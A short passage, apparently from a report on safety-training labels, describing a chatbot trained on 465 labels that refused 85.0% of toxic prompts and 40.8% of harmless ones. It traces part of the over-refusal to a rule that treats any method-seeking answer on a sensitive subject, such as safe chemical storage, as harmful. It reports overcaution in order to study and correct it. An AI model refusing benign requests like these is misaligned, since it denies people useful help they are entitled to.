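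Lyu and Rahmani trained a chatbot on 465 of these labels, repeating the training five times. On average, it refused 85.0% of toxic prompts but also 40.8% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. One rule that may have contributed to the refusals of harmless prompts counts any substantive answer as harmful compliance if the request concerns a sensitive subject and asks for a method. A question about how to store household chemicals safely could meet both conditions, and the system would then rank a refusal above a useful answer. A developer could find that rule in the record, change it and recompute every affected label.
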